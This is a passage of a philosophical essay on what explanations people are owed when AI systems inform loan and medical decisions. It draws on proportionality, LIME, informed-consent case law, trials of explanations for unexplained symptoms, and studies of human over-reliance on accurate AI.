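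The lender could have avoided this problem in a letter of about the same length by naming the missed payments and the postcode, which were the two largest factors. Yampolskiy's test of considering only the named factors would not have revealed the problem, because the missed payments and the short history alone give her a score of 591 in both versions, which is still a refusal. Adding the omitted factors together would not reveal it either, because they come to −3 both times. To find the difference, someone has to check what happens when each *omitted* factor changes.

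Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) proposes a similar test, in which a good explanation identifies a "point of intervention", a change to the input that would have led to the outcome the person wanted. Leaving out details does no harm unless it changes which point of intervention the explanation identifies. A driver who says the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch leaves out nearly all the physics of the engine but correctly explains what went wrong.

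The letter in version B might pass this test if we applied it narrowly. Few people can move house to get a loan, so someone looking for the most practical change would still pick the missed payments. The test works better if it also covers changes the applicant might demand from the lender, such as not using postcodes.

The example is simpler than a real neural network because its points add up, whereas in a network the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Missed payments might matter much more for someone with a short history, in which case neither factor can be given a fixed number of points. The lender can still check what the system would have decided about a slightly different application, but changing one factor at a time may miss factors that change the decision only in combination.

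### When more detail makes an explanation worse

Yampolskiy treats a lack of detail as a kind of inaccuracy, but a description of a cause can be too detailed. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, retold in *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets. Someone shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. Yablo thinks it is better to say she pecked because the target was red than because it was scarlet, and he even holds that the second claim is false. People who hear only about scarlet don't learn that she would have pecked at crimson too. A description can also be too general. It is wrong to say she pecked because the target was coloured, since she ignores green targets.

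A lender could tell an applicant that it refused her because she missed payments on 4 March, 4 April and 4 May. If the dates made no difference, "because you missed three payments" is a better explanation. The longer version is true, but it may make her wonder whether missing payments in the autumn would have been all right. The shorter one gives her a better idea of what would have happened in other circumstances.

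This doesn't justify the letter in version B. According to *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, proportionality concerns how fully a causal claim represents the dependence relations relevant to a particular effect. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* adds that the principle counts against *lossy* compression, which saves space by dropping some of the information that passes between cause and effect. The refusal depended on the postcode and not on the dates, so only omitting the postcode is lossy.

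Proportionality also leaves open which cause an explainer should mention. The applicant's score being below 600 fits the refusal best, since the lender refuses everyone below that mark and no one above it, but she would learn almost nothing from hearing this. Her missed payments fit less well, because some people with missed payments get loans, yet she would want to know about them. Yablo (2001), in *Superproportionality and mind-body relations*, warned against a perverted version of his principle that would do away with causal relations altogether. It would be a mistake to demand a perfect fit here.

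We may have no word for what causes an opaque system's behavior. Sophie's trainer knows what "red" means and that Sophie responds to it. A network, by contrast, might respond to a combination of forty factors that no one has named. The explainer then has to use the nearest familiar concept, which will be wrong in some cases.

### Simplified models as idealisations

*Explainable AI* is a set of methods for explaining an AI system's outputs in terms people can understand. Many of them build a simpler model of the system and explain that instead. A well-known method, LIME, makes many altered copies of one application, for instance with a higher income or smaller debts. It runs the original system on every copy and then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the real application. The formula shows which factors seem to have mattered most.

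The formula works quite differently from the network and sometimes gives different answers. Sullivan (2024) recounts in *SIDEs* that Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations "must be wrong" and that people should stop using opaque systems for high-stakes decisions.

The philosopher Will Fleisher replies that scientists regularly use false models to explain things. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as if its molecules took up no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but the law is close to the truth in many conditions, and students who learn it understand gases better. To explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, biologists have used a model with an infinite population that reproduces without sex. These false assumptions remove the effects of chance, which makes it easier to see how a bat benefits from returning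 favours. Scientists call such deliberate distortions *idealisations*.

Fleisher thinks LIME's simple formulas are idealisations too. They are easy to understand, show which factors to disregard, and draw attention to the patterns people care about. In one case, LIME revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies relied on snow in the background. The formula exposed this real fault even though it did not describe how the program worked.

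Chemists, however, know roughly when the ideal gas law fails and can check it against a more accurate equation. Users of explainable AI are often worse off. Fleisher admits that different methods can disagree about which factors mattered most for the same decision. Sullivan also defends idealisation in principle, but found that the leading methods for ranking factors and for describing what would have changed the outcome are subject to what she calls "idealization failure". She suggests ways to reduce it.

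Some philosophers doubt that the comparison with science works at all. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that scientific explanations must be true and that current AI explanations are a different kind of thing. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) takes the middle position that a faithful description of a reliable model can give people a weak kind of understanding without an actual explanation. The description tells them which features the model uses and how those features are connected with the model's subject.

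Páez's requirement is easier to meet if the lender separates the simplified model from what it tells the applicant. LIME's formula may be false as a description of the network, but a claim the lender derives from it, such as "without the missed payments, we would have accepted you", can still be exactly true. The lender can check that claim by running the original system on the application with the missed payments removed.

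Even so, Fleisher's comparison doesn't settle what to do about version B. A biologist who reads about an infinite population of bats knows that the assumption is false and can allow for it, but an applicant who reads a letter with two reasons can't tell that the lender has treated a third as zero.

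## What does a patient need to be told?

A patient can usually question the person who advises her, whereas a rejected loan applicant may have only a letter. Suppose Ruth, a 34-year-old singing teacher, has a racing heart, trembling hands and a swelling in her neck. She took tablets for eighteen months and felt well, but the symptoms came back when she stopped.

A doctor tells a patient that her thyroid, a gland at the front of the neck, is making too much hormone, and that this is why her heart races. He advises surgery to remove it, because the illness has returned once after tablets and the swelling is starting to press on her windpipe. She would then have to take a hormone tablet every day for life. She would also have about a one in a hundred risk of permanent hoarseness, because the nerves to the voice box run close behind the gland.

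He then goes through the alternatives. She could go back on the old tablets, which work for as long as she takes them. In rare cases they cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, and a sore throat or fever can be the first sign. Or she could swallow radioactive iodine, which destroys the gland over several months. She would then have to wait at least six months before trying for a baby. He would change his advice if a scan showed plenty of room around her windpipe, or if she thought any risk to her voice was too much.

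The doctor has left out the antibodies that overstimulate Ruth's thyroid, her exact hormone levels, and the name of her illness, Graves' disease. A complete causal explanation would include all this and also things no doctor knows, such as why Ruth fell ill and her sister did not.

Ruth can still do a lot with what she has heard. She can weigh a small risk to her voice against years of tablets, and she can tell the doctor that she hopes to have a child next year, which he may not have known. If she doubts his advice, she can ask another surgeon whether her windpipe really is narrowed. If she chooses the tablets, she knows to get a blood test if she has a sore throat, even though she doesn't know how the drug harms white blood cells.

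But she can't check the diagnosis herself, or tell whether the laboratory mixed up her blood sample. She also can't work out what will happen in situations the doctor hasn't mentioned. For example, the antibodies can remain in her blood after the operation, and if she becomes pregnant they can affect the baby's thyroid. If Ruth thinks the surgeon removed her illness along with the gland, she may not tell her midwife about it.

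The antibodies barely affect how Ruth compares the treatments today, but they could matter a great deal in two years. The doctor can deal with this by telling her to mention her thyroid illness in any pregnancy, without explaining what an antibody is. She can manage without knowing the mechanism here only because someone who understands it has picked out the consequence that matters to her.

### What courts make doctors disclose

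Courts used to judge how much a doctor should tell a patient mainly by what other doctors usually told theirs. In 1972, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected that standard in *Canterbury v. Spence*. Jerry Canterbury was 19 when a surgeon operated on his spine for back pain without telling him that such operations carried about a 1 per cent risk of paralysis. The next day he fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down.

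The court held that doctors must disclose *material* risks, which are those a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant in deciding whether to have the treatment. To win damages, a patient also had to show that a sensible person in that position would have refused the treatment if told of the risk. This second requirement resembles the idea of a *material omission*, leaving out something that would change what the listener decides, accepts or contests.

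Later that year, the Supreme Court of California took a similar view in *Cobbs v. Grant*. A surgeon had operated on Ralph Cobbs's ulcer after describing the operation but not its risks. Cobbs bled internally and lost his spleen, an injury that happens in about 5 per cent of such operations. The court said doctors must explain the available choices and their serious dangers in words a layperson can understand. But "a mini-course in medical science is not required", because patients care about the risk of death or injury and problems of recovery. Even taking a blood sample can, very rarely, lead to blood poisoning, a clot in the lung and death, as the court pointed out, so a doctor who listed every such possibility would not be helping the patient.

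The Supreme Court of the United Kingdom adopted a test of material risk in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, a condition that tends to make babies larger. Her obstetrician did not tell her about the 9 to 10 per cent chance that the baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. The obstetrician withheld this because she thought the risk of serious harm to the baby was very small and that most women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interest. The baby's shoulders got stuck, and he went without enough oxygen for 12 minutes and developed cerebral palsy. Since the obstetrician expected the information to change her patients' decisions, there is good reason to call it material.

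Under *Montgomery*, a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or ought to know, that this patient would probably consider it significant. Ruth teaches singing, so her doctor has to mention a 1 per cent chance of a hoarse voice, even though many people would accept that risk without much thought. The court added that bombarding a patient with technical information she can't be expected to grasp does not fulfil the doctor's duty.

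In all three cases, the doctors failed to mention risks, and Montgomery's doctor also failed to discuss an alternative. None of the patients complained that they hadn't been told how the treatment worked. The rulings therefore support the idea that patients need to know the reasons, not a complete causal explanation. However, the courts were deciding when doctors break the law, and a good doctor may owe her patients more.

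Doctors can lawfully leave some alternatives out. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that they have to tell a patient only about reasonable alternatives, and that they may decide which ones are reasonable if a responsible body of medical opinion would support their judgment. Ruth's doctor could therefore leave out the tablets if he and other responsible doctors thought them unsuitable for her, even if she would have disagreed. *Canterbury* and *Montgomery* also let doctors withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health. This exception recalls the old practice of hiding cancer diagnoses, and both courts warned doctors against applying it too broadly.

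### Agreeing to something without knowing all about it

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill argue that nobody can give fully specific consent and that doctors should stop treating it as the ideal. Ruth agrees to her operation under a description such as "taking out the thyroid". It could also be described as "cutting close to the nerves of the voice box", and she could agree to the first description without thinking of the second. A consent form of any length will omit some true descriptions of the operation, just as any list of a fire's causes omits some of them.

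Manson and O'Neill see consent as a way to set aside rules that normally protect people. A surgeon normally may not cut Ruth's neck. Her consent lifts that prohibition for this operation only, so the surgeon may not also remove a mole while she is asleep. She needs to understand what she is permitting and why, which takes much less than a full description of the surgery. Her consent doesn't count if someone has forced or deceived her.

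In an earlier article, *Some limits of informed consent* (2003), O'Neill proposed that doctors give patients a limited amount of accurate, relevant information, make it easy for them to get more, and let them withdraw their consent. Beger's opinion paper about trust in medical AI, *Not someone, but something* (2025), similarly argues that people don't need every detail of an operation to trust the surgeon, but they do need to be able to ask questions and get answers that make sense.

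These two safeguards work better for some treatments than for others. Ruth can stop taking tablets at any time, but she can't withdraw her consent to surgery while she is under anaesthetic or after the gland has been removed. When a treatment is irreversible, what the doctor says beforehand matters more. A right to further information also does little for a patient who doesn't know what to ask. O'Neill's approach therefore needs something like the courts' rule that doctors must volunteer the material risks, after which the patient can decide how much more she wants to hear.

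### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Sometimes a doctor couldn't explain how a treatment works even if the patient asked. In a 2019 article on opaque AI in medicine, the philosopher Alex John London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Doctors have also used lithium to stabilise people's moods for decades, and researchers still can't fully explain its effect.

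London argued that medicine differs from structural engineering, where well-developed theories let people predict whether a bridge will stand. In medicine, careful trials are often more reliable than theories about why a treatment works. He concluded that doctors should judge an opaque system by its accuracy in tests. He also thought choosing a less accurate system because people can understand it would lead to avoidable illness and death.

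*Ethics of AI in Medicine* (2024) argues that justification matters more to patients than explanation. On this view, patients care about how a treatment will affect their well-being and autonomy, not how it produces those effects. A treatment is justified if it serves something the patient values, such as a longer life, and adequate research shows that it works. The paper compares a treatment to a hammer, since we don't ask how a hammer works, only whether the person using it did a good job.

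This seems right about mechanisms. If trials showed that Ruth's operation worked, she could sensibly agree to it even if nobody knew why. But "explanation" can also mean an account of why this doctor recommended this treatment to this patient, and London's examples don't show that patients can do without that. A doctor who prescribed aspirin in 1950 couldn't have said how it relieved pain, but she could have said that the patient had a headache, that aspirin helps most people with headaches, and that he had no stomach ulcer to make it dangerous.

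*Ethics of AI in Medicine* also holds that patients need normative reasons, not motivating ones. But a patient would probably want to know if her surgeon had a motive such as earning a fee for each operation, because that affects how far she can rely on his judgment.

Chan (2023) answers London similarly in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it works, but she knows why she prescribed it. Her patient has unstable moods, the trials included people of a similar age, and the drug helped a certain share of them. A doctor who passes on an opaque system's advice may know only how likely the treatment is to succeed, not which facts about the patient mattered.

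In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) think Chan exaggerates the difference. A doctor can check whether her patient resembles the people in a system's training data, just as she can check who took part in a drug trial. They also compare opaque AI with idiopathic diagnoses, in which doctors recognise a condition without knowing its cause. They reviewed 34 papers and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable, and no trend in either direction over time.

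Blackman and Veerapen's check would help a doctor judge whether the system is likely to be right about patients like hers. This may be enough when an AI system looks for a disease in a photograph of the eye. However, one such program outperformed specialists in development, then struggled in a Thai hospital where poor lighting spoiled many images. A treatment recommendation is harder to judge because the best treatment depends partly on what the patient wants. If a system recommends surgery for Ruth, she could know that its training data included many women of her age and still not know whether it had given any weight to her voice.

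### When the reasons have to include more

IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, ranked them by how much they extended life, not by the quality of that life. A patient might prefer to give up some months to avoid a harsh treatment. If her doctor told her only that the system ranked one treatment first and was usually accurate, she would not know that the ranking left out what mattered most to her. The ethicist Rosalind McDougall used this case to argue that designers should build medical AI that can take patients' values into account. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* accepts a weaker requirement, that doctors understand a system's goals and tell patients about them. A doctor justifying a treatment to a patient therefore needs to explain at least what goal the recommendation was meant to serve.

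The philosophers Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argue that if doctors can't understand why an opaque system reached a decision, they can't explain it to the patient, who then can't make an informed choice. If "why" refers to the biological mechanism or the system's inner workings, the history of aspirin is a good reply, since patients made informed choices about it for decades before anyone knew how it worked. The argument is stronger if "why" means the reasons for favouring this treatment over the others, because a patient needs those reasons to choose between treatments.

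Chan offers several other reasons why doctors should be able to explain a diagnosis or a treatment. Some patients refuse to believe bad news because they lack information, and an explanation may persuade them to start treatment. Others give up a treatment because of its side effects, and research has found that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to continue. This is a correlation, and doctors who answer every question may also be better in other ways. A doctor may also need to know roughly how a treatment works to relieve its side effects without making it less effective.

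Chan also thinks informative answers show respect for a patient's dignity. He quotes a stem cell transplant survivor who said not everyone wants lots of information, but she and her family did. When they didn't get it, they felt the doctors were deliberately hiding things.

These arguments support a doctor's duty to be *able* to explain more strongly than a duty to tell every patient everything. Ruth's doctor has to know about the antibodies to warn her about pregnancy, but Ruth may never want to hear about them. Chan says doctors should not rely on opaque systems unless they can confirm a system's suggestion independently or the patient is in such a bad state that she has little to lose.

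When patients do want to know more, they often want a different kind of information rather than more detail about mechanisms. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, imagine a patient who asks why her ultrasound scan involved a contrast agent, a substance injected into the blood. A professional could reply that the agent reflects sound waves strongly and so reveals areas with high blood flow, such as tumours. This answers her question, but she may have been wondering which disease the doctors suspected and what side effects to expect. By contrast, a heavy smoker who asks why he has lung cancer gets a good answer if the doctor mentions his smoking, although a deeper explanation would describe the mutations in his lung cells.

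Ploug and Holm describe three interests that may lie behind a patient's questions. She may want to know how certain a diagnosis is, and need to hear about the evidence for it. She may have expected something else, and need to know why the answer is different. Ruth, for instance, might ask why she needs an operation when a neighbour with the same symptoms takes tablets. A patient may also suspect that something is wrong, perhaps because a company with an interest in the result developed the AI system. Her doctor should find out what worries her, and she may need a second opinion more than an explanation.

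A complete account of an AI system's calculations would help with hardly any of these questions, just as Yampolskiy's mortgage applicant would learn very little from a full list of weights. Ploug and Holm expect many patients, perhaps most, to ask for no explanation because they trust the people treating them.

We can also ask doctors to disclose too much. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* (Ursin, Timmermann and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things to tell patients before an AI system examines photographs of their eyes for damage from diabetes. The system discussed in the paper detects 87.2 per cent of cases and correctly clears 90.7 per cent of people without the disease, so it misses about 13 in every 100 people who have it. The list includes this risk of error, the right to a second opinion from a doctor, and the system's lack of oversight by a doctor. Ursin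 and colleagues think that hiding the lack of oversight may be deceitful, even where the law does not require doctors to mention it.

Those three items could easily affect whether someone has the test or trusts the result. But the list also includes the risk of a cyber-attack and an explanation of how the system learned from examples. Most people deciding whether to have their eyes photographed would not find these significant, and explaining them to everyone would move doctors towards the mini-course that the California court said was unnecessary. Doctors could save such details for patients who ask.

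### When the doctor has no firm diagnosis

Ruth's doctor knows what is wrong with her, but many patients have symptoms that no test can explain. According to *Multiple Symptoms Study 3* (Burton, Mooney and colleagues, 2025), up to 40 per cent of consultations in general practice involve persistent symptoms out of proportion to any detectable disease. Telling these patients that their tests show nothing usually reassures them only briefly and can leave them feeling stuck and disbelieved.

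K. B. Thomas, a British general practitioner, tested whether what a doctor says affects patients who have no definite diagnosis. In his first trial, *The consultation and the therapeutic illusion* (Thomas, 1978), he randomly divided 200 of them into two groups. He named the symptoms of one group as if they were a diagnosis and prescribed medicine. He told the other group that they had no evidence of disease and so needed no treatment. The two groups did equally well, judged by whether patients came back within a month and whether they said they were better.

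His second trial, *General practice consultations* (1987), produced a very different result. He again took 200 patients with no definite diagnosis and gave each a "positive" or a "non-positive" consultation, with or without treatment. Two weeks later, 64 per cent of the patients who had a positive consultation had got better, compared with 39 per cent of the others. Those who had a positive consultation were also more satisfied. Treatment made almost no difference, as 53 per cent of patients got better with it and 50 per cent without it.

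According to the researcher Jeremy Howick, Thomas told patients in the positive consultations that he knew exactly what was wrong and that they would soon be better. In the others, he said, "I cannot be certain what is the matter with you," and if he prescribed something, he added that he wasn't sure it would work. Thomas knew which kind of consultation each patient was having, so his expectations could have affected the results. But Howick reports that Thomas hoped to prove that a positive manner had no health benefits, and expectations of that kind would have pushed the results toward showing no benefit.

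In the 1987 trial, Thomas mainly varied how confident he sounded, so the trial doesn't clearly show that patients benefit from an explanation. He told half of them that he knew exactly what was wrong, although by his own description none had a definite diagnosis. A false explanation given with the same confidence might have helped them just as much.

The comparison group also heard something unusually discouraging. Thomas did not test the obvious honest alternative, which is to say, "I can't find anything serious, symptoms like yours usually clear up within a couple of weeks, and you should come back if they don't." This admits what the doctor doesn't know but gives the patient good reason to be optimistic. In the 1978 trial, the untreated patients heard something a little like this, and they did as well as those who got a diagnosis and medicine. The expression of doubt may have done the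 harm in 1987, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

Chan cites research suggesting that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits not knowing an answer and promises to look into it than in one who brushes the question aside. Thomas's results don't contradict this, because he admitted ignorance to the patients in his non-positive group without promising to investigate, though he did ask them to call if anything changed.

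A much later trial gave patients real explanations. *Effectiveness of a symptom-clinic intervention delivered by general practitioners* (Burton, Mooney and Sutton, *The Lancet*, 2024) tested a "symptoms clinic" for people with several long-lasting unexplained symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 354 people in England to usual care alone or usual care plus the clinic. Specially trained general practitioners saw the clinic patients for about 50 minutes, then for up to three shorter appointments.

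The doctors began by showing patients that they took the illness seriously. They then worked out an explanation with each patient and used it to plan ways of managing the symptoms. An explanation might combine the way the brain processes signals from the body, the patient's responses to her symptoms, and events in her life. Someone with a pounding heart might learn that the nervous system can become more sensitive to ordinary signals, and that worrying about them can make it more sensitive still. She could then try something that might calm her nervous system.

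Both groups started at about 15 on a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 30. After a year, the average score was 12.2 in the clinic group and 14.1 in the other. After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, Burton and colleagues estimated the benefit at 1.82 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.97 to 2.67.

They regard 2.3 points as the smallest difference that matters to patients, so the average benefit fell short of it. They reply that the average hides a large benefit for some people. For every five patients who attended the clinic, one more than under usual care improved by at least 4.6 points. Critics were not convinced. In a letter to *The Lancet* that appears in Virology Blog's *Trial by Error* (2025), they objected that participants still had a poor quality of life after the treatment. (One of the critics holds a university post that depends largely on donations,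 many of them from patients with chronic fatigue syndrome and related conditions.)

Even if the clinic works, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations. Clinic patients also got up to two hours with an attentive doctor and a plan for managing their symptoms, and the other group got neither. The patients knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, and about a fifth of them did not provide final results. Burton and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of attention alone, but argue that such an effect should fade, whereas the difference between the groups grew between six and twelve months. In interviews with 19 participants, they found signs that the explanations had helped people make sense of their symptoms and act on them. This is some evidence for the researchers' view, although people who feel better may credit whatever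 they remember most clearly.

Earlier research gives little reason to think that information would be enough without the rest of the treatment. Burton and colleagues mention a German trial in which doctors gave explanatory information at the end of a single consultation, which had no meaningful effect. The review *Communication interventions for medically unexplained symptom conditions in general practice* compared four trials that measured patients' physical symptoms after a year, and none found a significant improvement. Some of the trials had trained doctors to link such symptoms to mental distress.

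The explanations in the symptoms clinic also went beyond the reasons for a treatment. They were partly about mechanisms, which *Ethics of AI in Medicine* says patients can do without. Ruth can leave the mechanism to her doctor because he knows what is wrong and has a treatment that works. The clinic's patients had neither a firm diagnosis nor an effective treatment, and much of what troubled them was not knowing why they felt ill.

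To find out what the explanations contributed, researchers would have to give two groups the same long appointments with the same doctors, but give explanations to only one group. They would also have to check whether the explanations were correct, which the trial did not measure. The clinic's doctors aimed for an explanation that was useful, "good enough" and acceptable to the patient.

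## Which purposes do reasons serve, and which need the causes?

An explanation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Ruth could choose between surgery and tablets without hearing about antibodies. But if the laboratory had mixed up her blood sample, nobody could find the mistake by going over the doctor's reasons for advising surgery, because they would be good reasons for the patient whose blood was tested.

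The purpose matters just as much in version B of the lender's refusal. In the letter, the lender cited only the applicant's missed payments and short credit history, but she would have got the loan if not for her postcode.

### Five uses for an explanation

To *accept* the refusal, the applicant has to believe that the lender had good grounds and treated her like everyone else. She can easily understand "You missed three payments", and learning how many points each missed payment took off her score would add little. Plain reasons are usually enough here, as long as she trusts the lender. She needs that trust because she can't tell from her own letter whether other people with the same record got loans.

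To *contest* the refusal, she has to know what the lender relied on. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, points out that a decision can be mistaken because of faulty data, missing information or bad reasoning. If the missed payments belonged to another woman with the same name, the applicant needs only to see the data. If she thinks that a postcode should not count against anyone, she accepts the lender's facts but objects to how it used them, so she has to know that it counted her postcode against her. The reasons she is given must therefore be faithful to how the lender decided, because a list of sensible reasons for refusing people like her would give her nothing to object to.

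People may also need help to judge the reasons they get. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that her debts were too high for her income. She can't tell whether this justified a refusal unless she knows what lenders normally accept.

To *get a different result*, she has to know what change would be enough, and a true reason can mislead her about that. Her short credit history did count against her, but if she spends years building a longer one and nothing else changes, she will still fall three points short. "With no missed payments on your record, we would have lent to you" is much more useful. This is causal information, because it describes what would have happened if something had been different, but it is only a tiny part of the causal history. The lender can test it on the original system even if nobody understands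 why the system penalises her postcode. The lender should also warn her if it expects to change its rules before she can reapply.

To *hold someone responsible*, she needs to know who did what. Somebody chose to feed postcodes into the system, somebody tested it or failed to, and a manager approved it. Each of them can give reasons, but these alone don't establish whose conduct made a difference, or what each could have foreseen. An investigator has to work out the causes, though mostly those that are people's actions.

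To *find and repair a fault*, people may need much more causal detail. Suppose the postcode penalty arose because a programmer accidentally joined two databases wrongly. No account of the lender's reasons would include this error, since nobody thought it counted in favour of refusing anyone. It was only a cause, like Anna's coffee. The applicant can leave this detail to the engineers, who need it to repair the system.

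Even engineers can sometimes explain an error without examining the software's internal workings. Tesla's driving software once misclassified a full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars on the motorway. Buijsman notes that the moon's shape and colour are enough to explain that error, although subtler ones are harder to diagnose. Some faults don't appear in the explanation of any single decision. Robbins describes a program that identifies cancerous moles but performs poorly on dark skin. Skin colour was not one of the factors it used, so people could discover the problem only by comparing its results across groups of patients.

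| Purpose | What the person must know | Who needs causal detail |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a decision | The main considerations, and that the decision-maker is honest and competent | Usually nobody |
| Contesting it | The facts used, and the considerations that produced the decision | Whoever checks that the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Getting a different result | A change that would be enough and that she can make | The decision-maker, to test whether the change would work |
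| Holding someone responsible | Who did what, what they knew, and what difference it made | An investigator, mainly about people's conduct |
| Finding and repairing a fault | Where the process went wrong | An engineer or auditor |

None of these purposes requires a complete causal explanation, and the person who needs causal detail is often not the person affected by the decision. But people's purposes change, and a patient who is at first satisfied with her doctor's reasons may later want to know who made a mistake. By then it is too late to start keeping records, so a short explanation can be enough for her only if someone has kept the records needed for a fuller one.

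### The case for reliability alone

Some philosophers think an accurate AI system needs no explanation, even when the stakes are high. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend a version of this view, which Buijsman (2023) discusses in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* Their version draws on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't say how the process works. On this view, a doctor could trust a dose of chemotherapy because a reliable system recommended it.

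For Durán and Jongsma, a reliable program needs more than a good test score. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might test well, but it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face is a poor guide to criminality.

They also argue that methods for explaining opaque systems lead to a regress. Suppose a second program produces a coloured map of the parts of an X-ray that mattered most to the first. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the map. If that takes a third program, she will need a reason to believe that one too. Buijsman replies that some explanations correctly describe part of a system's behaviour while leaving the rest opaque. The lender's claim about the missed payments is an example. The regress stops there because the lender can check the claim on the original system.

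Maya Krishnan, another philosopher on this side, considers several reasons for wanting explanations and argues that people can get what they want in other ways. To find discrimination, they can examine a system's results and training data. When a person and a system disagree, she thinks it helps to know which features each relied on, and that agreement counts for more if they used different evidence. Buijsman largely accepts her point about discrimination but not the one about disagreement. When two doctors study the same scan and reach opposite conclusions, they ask each other why, because listing what they looked at doesn't settle the matter.

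A system's reliability gives people a good reason to accept its decisions, but is less helpful when they want to contest one. If a system is right 95 times out of 100, a patient can sensibly follow its advice. But if she suspects that her case is one of the other five, she can't use that figure to find out.

Reliability can also be hard to measure. Lazar (2024), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, considers a judge who keeps a defendant in jail because a program predicts that he will commit another crime. Nobody will ever know whether he would have done so if released. The lender likewise never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

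### When a more accurate system makes worse decisions

Buijsman reads the arguments for reliability, including London's defence of opaque systems in medicine, as claims about outcomes, and his reply grants that outcomes are what matter. On this view, a criminal trial is a just procedure if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough, and an AI system is acceptable if it is right often enough. But in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision, so what matters is how often that person is right, and a more accurate system doesn't guarantee that they will be right more often.

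People can go wrong by ignoring good advice. In a 2023 study by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the answer of an AI system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their own answer. They earned extra money for each correct answer. According to Buijsman, people got 55.5 per cent right without the system and only 53.9 per cent with it, because they kept their original answer in 72 per cent of the cases where it differed from the system's.

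These figures are hard to reconcile. If people start at 55.5 per cent and switch to the system's answer equally often whether it is right or wrong, then following it in 28 per cent of disagreements should raise their score by about 8.5 points (28 per cent of the gap between 55.5 and 86). Either they switched more often when the system was wrong, or the figures come from groups that started at different levels. The study is better evidence that people fail to use good advice than that the advice lowered their scores.

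People can also rely on a system too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with the help of AI. Recruiters with an 85 per cent accurate system did worse overall than those with a 75 per cent accurate one. They spent less time on the task and clicked on less of the material. Experience improved recruiters' performance with the weaker system but reduced it with the stronger one. The study compared two AI systems, so it doesn't by itself show that recruiters would do better without AI, but it does show that an employer could buy the more accurate system and make worse hires.

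A 2023 study of 758 management consultants found that using GPT-4, an AI model that writes text, improved their performance on a product innovation task by 40 per cent but made their ideas more alike. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked some of the context, consultants who used it gave answers that were 23 per cent worse than those of consultants working alone. Brief training in how to use the model increased the drop from 16 per cent to 29 per cent. Buijsman thinks that the consultants probably copied GPT-4's answers with less thought. A newer model might handle that problem better, but users would still need to notice the problems it couldn't handle.

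Publishing an accuracy figure isn't enough to solve this. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, people agreed with a system 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. Their trust rose with the stated accuracy, but by far too little.

### Do explanations improve these decisions?

Explanations might help people who don't know when to follow a system, but the evidence is mixed. Buijsman cites several studies in which researchers showed people how much each factor had contributed to an output, or what would have changed that output. This made little or no difference to how well people relied on the system or how well they performed.

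Buijsman argues that the methods failed to explain anything. He has an independent test for this, which is whether people can predict what the system will do with a new case. In some of these studies people became no better at predicting, so they had probably not understood the system. Without an independent test, a defender of explanations could dismiss any disappointing study by saying that its explanations weren't real ones.

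Other studies found more benefit from explanations. When researchers designed explanations to make a particular system's answers easier to check, people were less likely to rely on it when they shouldn't, and they performed better overall. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided answers either with or without an explanation. Those who saw only answers relied on it more. When the chatbot later started making more mistakes, they kept relying on it just as much, and those who had relied on it most did worst.

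The helpful explanations seem to have worked by letting people check the answer, which doesn't require knowing how the system calculated it. Someone can follow the steps to a puzzle's solution herself, but a list of the factors that influenced the system gives her much less to check. If that is why the explanations helped, the studies support giving decision-makers good reasons more than giving them causal detail.

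Buijsman's second argument about outcomes concerns mistakes that people discover later. A procedure improves if those it has wronged can object, and if someone can work out what happened and prevent it from happening again. Both are harder when nobody knows why the system produced its output. He admits that targeted repairs may be partly wishful thinking. Engineers often have little choice but to retrain a system on different data, however much they know about the fault. Researchers can now locate some of the parts of a neural network that produce a certain behaviour and adjust them, but the adjustments can have unintended effects.

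### What people are owed, whatever the outcome

Several philosophers think people are entitled to explanations whether or not these lead to better decisions. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent one's own interests. Before a decision, people need to understand the rules well enough to pursue their goals within them. Afterwards, they need to be able to get mistakes and unfair treatment corrected. Bram Vaassen similarly argues that people need explanations to shape their lives according to their own goals and preferences.

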